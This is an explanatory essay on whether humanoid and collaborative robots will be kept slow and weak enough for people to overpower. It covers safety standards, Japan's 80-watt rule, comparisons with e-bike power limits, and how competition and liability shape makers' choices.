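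Measurements of lost production time are scarcer than figures for permitted speeds. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) estimated the loss for robots that slow down or stop when people approach, which is a different safeguard from limiting contact. The researchers recorded a robot and its human co-workers making ten electric motors, then replayed the recordings with different safety rules. Slowing the robot according to where people were added 9% to production time. A conventional rule, which stops the robot whenever anything comes within 20 cm of the table, added 23%. Ten motors is a small sample, but the difference suggests that better sensing can recover much of the time lost to safety rules.

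Padding and better measurement may recover some more of the lost speed. Svarny and colleagues dropped the two arms onto a force sensor hundreds of times and found that the impact force varied by more than 100% with the arm's position, so a single speed limit for the whole workspace is needlessly slow in some places. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) found that soft coverings raised the speed at which an arm could safely hit someone, and reported this as a gain in productivity.

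Speed matters less in a home robot. If it takes three hours to fold the laundry while the family is out, nobody loses much. A household therefore loses far less from a slow robot than from a weak one.

### What makers are choosing

Brad Porter's company Cobot has gone furthest in making gentle robots. Its wheeled robots push carts in hospitals and sort parts in factories. They move at walking speed and have no crushing grip. "We're not trying to crush watermelons", Porter said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. A cart on good wheels needs only a small push, so Cobot loses little by keeping its robots weak.

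1X also advertises low energy, but it has made NEO lighter and softer rather than weaker. Prather and Keller, drawing on a database of more than 160 humanoid models, name only 1X and Clone as makers that don't cover their robots in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. The average humanoid in that database weighs 66 kg.

Boston Dynamics sells Atlas to industry, where its ability to lift 50 kg is a selling point. Figure wants to serve both factories and homes with a robot that carries 20 kg and walks slowly. Its former safety chief alleges that an earlier model could fracture a skull. The Californian company Noble Machines is developing a two-legged robot for mines, construction sites and other dangerous places. Its chief executive, Wei Ding, told the Journal that sending a robot in place of a person is itself a safety measure. He has a point, and where nobody is within reach, there is also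 no safety reason to make the robot weak.

Tesla's ambitions have grown since 2021, when Musk presented the robot as something people could run from. In November 2025 he told shareholders that Optimus was an "infinite money glitch" that could make the world economy 10 or even 100 times larger, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk says Tesla's robot could follow people around to stop crime* (2025). A robot meant to replace most physical labour must be strong enough to do the heavy parts. Tesla does not seem to have withdrawn its promise that people could overpower the robot, but it has not published a force limit that would guarantee this.

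### Robots that must not be overpowered

At the same meeting, Musk suggested giving convicted offenders a free Optimus instead of a prison sentence. He said the robot would "follow you around and stop you doing crime" and called this a more humane way to contain future crime.

A slow, weak robot could do part of this job by filming the offender and calling the police. But at 5 mph it would lose anyone who jogged away, and it would lose most struggles. With the same grip on the floor as in the earlier shoving example, the 57 kg Tesla Bot would start to slip at about 335 newtons, and an 80 kg man at about 470. To stop a burglary by force, Optimus would have to be faster and stronger than the burglar, and therefore than most of the people it might wrongly pursue. Musk was speculating and announced no product, so this is weak evidence of what Tesla will build, but it does show how easily a new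 use can make the 2021 promise inconvenient.

Armies and police forces consider a robot defective if people can overpower it. The American start-up Foundation markets its Phantom humanoid for military work. Police already use powerful robots. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot, which needed neither speed nor a strong grip.

Boston Dynamics, Agility, Unitree and three other companies pledged in 2022 not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots, but the pledge doesn't limit speed or strength. Most safety rules don't cover military and police robots. ISO 10218 excludes them, and European machinery law exempts equipment designed specially for armies and police forces. So even if household robots were strictly limited, some companies would still develop strong humanoids, and their motors and designs could later be used in civilian models.

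### What the rules require

Standards bodies such as ISO cannot punish makers who ignore their standards. A standard becomes binding when a law or contract requires it, but even without that, courts and inspectors often treat it as evidence of what a careful maker would do.

Hartmann and colleagues explain that ISO 10218:2025, which contains the contact limits, drops the term "collaborative robot" and uses "collaborative" only to describe applications. An arm that can safely hand a worker a sponge may not be safe holding a knife, so the person who installs it has to assess the whole task. The standard excludes robots for the home, medicine, serving the public and lifting people, which covers nearly everything a household would want from a humanoid.

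The same standard does give makers a reason to keep robots weak. It defines Class I robots as those with a moving arm of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a top speed of 250 mm/s. It allows their safety circuits to be less reliable, and therefore cheaper, than those of stronger robots. The required levels allow a safety function to fail dangerously up to once in 100,000 hours in a Class I robot, compared with once in a million hours in other robots. A Class I robot could open the door and hold the saucepan listed in the table, but could not carry the crate.

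Personal-care robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers robots that serve, physically assist or carry people. Under the standard, makers set limits on speed and force based on a risk assessment, and no single maximum applies to every robot.

ISO is still writing ISO 25785-1, its standard for industrial robots that have to balance. Mint reported that the expert panel expects to publish it by mid-2028. In Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* (2026), David Brandt, chief technology officer of the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, argues that where a fall could seriously hurt someone, the systems that keep a humanoid upright should meet the highest reliability level used for machinery, less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. A million humanoids each working 2,000 hours a year would then have at most 200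 such failures annually. At the lower level he accepts for controlled workplaces, they could have up to 6,000. Brandt's company competes with humanoid makers, but his method is the normal one for factory machinery.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding, covers both home and factory machines, and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires makers to reduce risks, protect safety functions against tampering and hacking, and design autonomous machines to respond adequately to people. An outside assessor must approve certain safety components that learn. The regulation sets no maximum force or speed for robots.

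American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, but the federal workplace regulator has no standard specific to robots. Companies must report dangerous defects in household products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek a recall. This mostly happens after something has gone wrong. In early 2026, a committee under China's industry ministry published a framework for humanoid standards, with safety and ethics as one branch. Most Chinese standards of this kind are recommendations, and none appears to set a general limit on a humanoid's strength.

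| Rule | Binding? | Caps strength or speed? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 (industrial robots) | only through law or contract | no general cap; limits for contact and for manual programming |
| ISO 13482 (personal-care robots) | only through law or contract | no single figure; maker sets limits |
| ISO 25785-1 (balancing robots in industry) | unfinished | undecided |
| EU Machinery Regulation | yes, from January 2027 | neither |
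| US workplace and consumer law | yes | neither |
| China's humanoid standards | mostly not | no general cap known |
| Japan's workplace ordinance | yes | neither, but stricter duties above 80 W |

### Whether any law lets people overpower a robot

No jurisdiction appears to require that a person be able to overpower a robot. The closest official text is *産業用ロボットに係る労働安全衛生規則第150条の４の施行通達の一部改正に当たっての留意事項について* (2013), guidance from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare that accompanied a change to the country's workplace rules. It covers the risk of a person being caught between an industrial robot's arm and something solid. An employer can treat that risk as acceptable if, for example, there is always a gap of at least 50 cm, or if human strength alone can free the trapped person once the drive power is off.

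The Japanese test is an example of acceptable safety, not a requirement, since the employer can choose the gap instead. It also covers a robot that has stopped pushing, while Musk's promise concerned one that was still pushing. Blue would pass the test easily, but a highly geared arm might not.

A rule of this kind already exists for refrigerators. After children suffocated inside discarded ones, the United States passed a law in 1956 requiring household refrigerator doors to open from the inside. The regulation sets the force at 15 pounds (67 newtons), low enough for a small child. A similar rule for robots could set how hard a trapped person must push to get free, whether the power is on or off. Refrigerator makers could comply without losing performance by replacing latches with magnetic seals, but a robot whose arms gave way at 67 newtons would drop the crate of bottles.

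### Japan's 80-watt threshold

Japan also has the best precedent for tying a robot's legal treatment to its power. After a series of accidents, it adopted safety rules for industrial robots in 1983 that required a robot with a motor of more than 80 watts to stand behind a fence wherever touching it could be dangerous. Japan Robot Association (2018) notes that a machine whose largest drive motor is rated at 80 watts or less doesn't count as an industrial robot.

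The threshold was easy to check but crude. Because only the largest motor counts, a humanoid with an 80-watt motor in each of its 28 joints would fall below it, even though the motors total 2,240 watts.

Manufacturers wanted people and stronger robots to share a workspace. In *e-News No. 25* (2013), Kawasaki Robotics told customers about a proposal to relax the fence rule and hoped the change would make factories more efficient. The ministry changed its interpretation that December. Employers could omit the fence if a risk assessment found no danger from contact, or if the robot complied with ISO 10218. FANUC then brought out a fenceless robot that can carry 35 kg, according to TÜV Rheinland's *A collaborative robot closer to humans safer to work with*.

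*Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots* (Saito, Hoshi and colleagues, 2015) describes the survey behind the decision. Of 50 Japanese robot makers and users, 42% expected to allow people and robots to work together. But 44% of the makers and 36% of the users collected no information about accidents, which left them a poor basis for assessing risks. Saito and colleagues therefore proposed requiring companies to document their assessments, and the ministry largely agreed.

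There are safety reasons for this change, so it would be unfair to call it a simple surrender to industry. A risk assessment can cover hazards that a limit on motor wattage misses, such as a sharp tool or a tight gap. ISO had already moved away from the fixed figures in its 2006 standard for similar reasons. The ministry's guidance even favours physical limits, because its example of a robot with acceptable force and energy is one whose structure, rather than its control system, keeps them low. But the new approach depends on the assessor's competence and honesty, whereas anyone can check a motor's wattage by reading its label.

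### Electric bicycles

The European Union limits electric bicycles more directly. The law treats an electric bike as a bicycle if its motor has a continuous rated power of no more than 250 watts, helps only while the rider pedals, and cuts out by 25 km/h. Its rider generally needs no licence, registration or insurance. More powerful or faster machines are also legal, but they fall under rules like those for mopeds.

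Manufacturers have largely kept to the speed limit. In Germany, the largest market, bikes that assist up to 45 km/h make up less than 1% of sales, because most buyers prefer a slower bike without the paperwork. The power limit has worked less well. It applies to continuous power, and bicycle motors, like robot motors, can briefly deliver far more. The Chinese drone maker DJI sells a bicycle motor rated at 250 watts that peaks at 1,000. By 2025 Germany's cycle industry association was proposing a 750-watt limit on peak power, partly to stop manufacturers from competing to raise it.

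Riders also tamper with their bikes. A common device sits between the wheel sensor and the motor and reports half the true speed, so the motor keeps helping up to 50 km/h. Bosch, a leading motor maker, has programmed its systems to detect such tampering and cut the assistance. In France, people who remove the limiter face up to a year in prison and a €30,000 fine. Dutch police test suspicious bikes on rollers, and British police, who enforce almost the same limits, seize hundreds of illegal machines a year. Police figures can't show what share of riders tamper, because police stop the bikes that look too fast. Surveys may undercount them, because people who have altered their bikes have good reason not to admit it.

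A similar cap would be harder to enforce on robots. Police can see a bicycle doing 45 km/h on a public road, but nobody inspects the robots in people's kitchens. The cap would also restrict owners more. A cyclist limited to 25 km/h still gets to work, only later, but a robot too weak to lift a crate can't deliver it. Wattage is also a worse guide to danger in a robot than in a bicycle, because the harm depends on the robot's gearing, its weight and what it is holding.

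Buyers accept a slower electric bike because the law makes it easier to own. ISO's Class I already offers a similar trade-off for industrial robots. A government could do the same for home robots by letting makers sell light, slow ones with a simple declaration, while requiring independent crash and fall tests for heavier or stronger ones. It would have to define the class by peak force, speed and weight, measured with software limits removed, or makers would exploit the difference between rated and peak power as they have with electric bikes.

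### Competition, liability and buyers

In the pessimistic case, any maker that alone keeps its robots weak will lose customers. Prather and Keller count more than 120 companies developing humanoids and say that the return on buying one remains unclear. A company struggling to show that its robot pays for itself has a strong incentive to offer a few more kilograms of payload. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start working outside cages within 18 months, before the standards for them are ready. Early competitors could therefore establish how strong a humanoid normally is before ISO publishes those standards.

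Users can also loosen a robot's limits after the sale. *Is safety a barrier to widespread collaborative robot adoption*, from the gripper maker Robotiq, acknowledges that users often have to override a collaborative robot's safety limits to get its full capabilities. Hyundai Robotics' manual *Robot limiting parameters* gives a default force limit of 150 newtons, which the user can set anywhere from 50 to 1,000. Raising it can be legitimate, for example when the robot works behind a fence.

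But liability gives makers a reason to keep robots weak, since a maker whose robot injures someone may have to pay. From December 2026, new EU rules on product liability explicitly cover software, so a faulty update that raises a force limit could also leave the maker liable. Whether liability is large enough to matter depends on the injury rate. Suppose a robot works 2,000 hours a year near people, seriously injures someone once in 10 million hours, and each injury costs the maker $2 million. The expected cost is $400 per robot per year. If weaker motors halved the injuries, the maker would save $200 a year, but a customer might willingly pay that much for more lifting capacity. At ten times the injury rate, the saving would be $2,000, and weaker motors would start to look profitable. These figures are invented, and insurers have little real data to replace them with because exposure hours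 aren't published.

Buyers can reward gentleness too. Parents choosing a robot for a home with a toddler may well prefer a soft, light one. Daily Sabah's *Collaborative robots or cobots work alongside humans* (2018) reported that large Japanese makers long dismissed robots that work beside people as a low-margin niche, then had to catch up when demand grew. But those buyers rewarded robots that stopped or yielded on contact, not necessarily weak ones, and FANUC met the demand with an arm that carries 35 kg.

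Commercial pressure seems likely to keep home robots light, because a lighter robot needs less material, runs longer on a battery and does less damage when it falls, but it gives makers much less reason to keep them weak. NEO already weighs half as much as the Tesla Bot and is claimed to lift slightly more than the Tesla Bot's 68 kg, and its rivals will probably try to match both figures. Almost nothing supports the premise that makers will limit the strength of factory and military robots.
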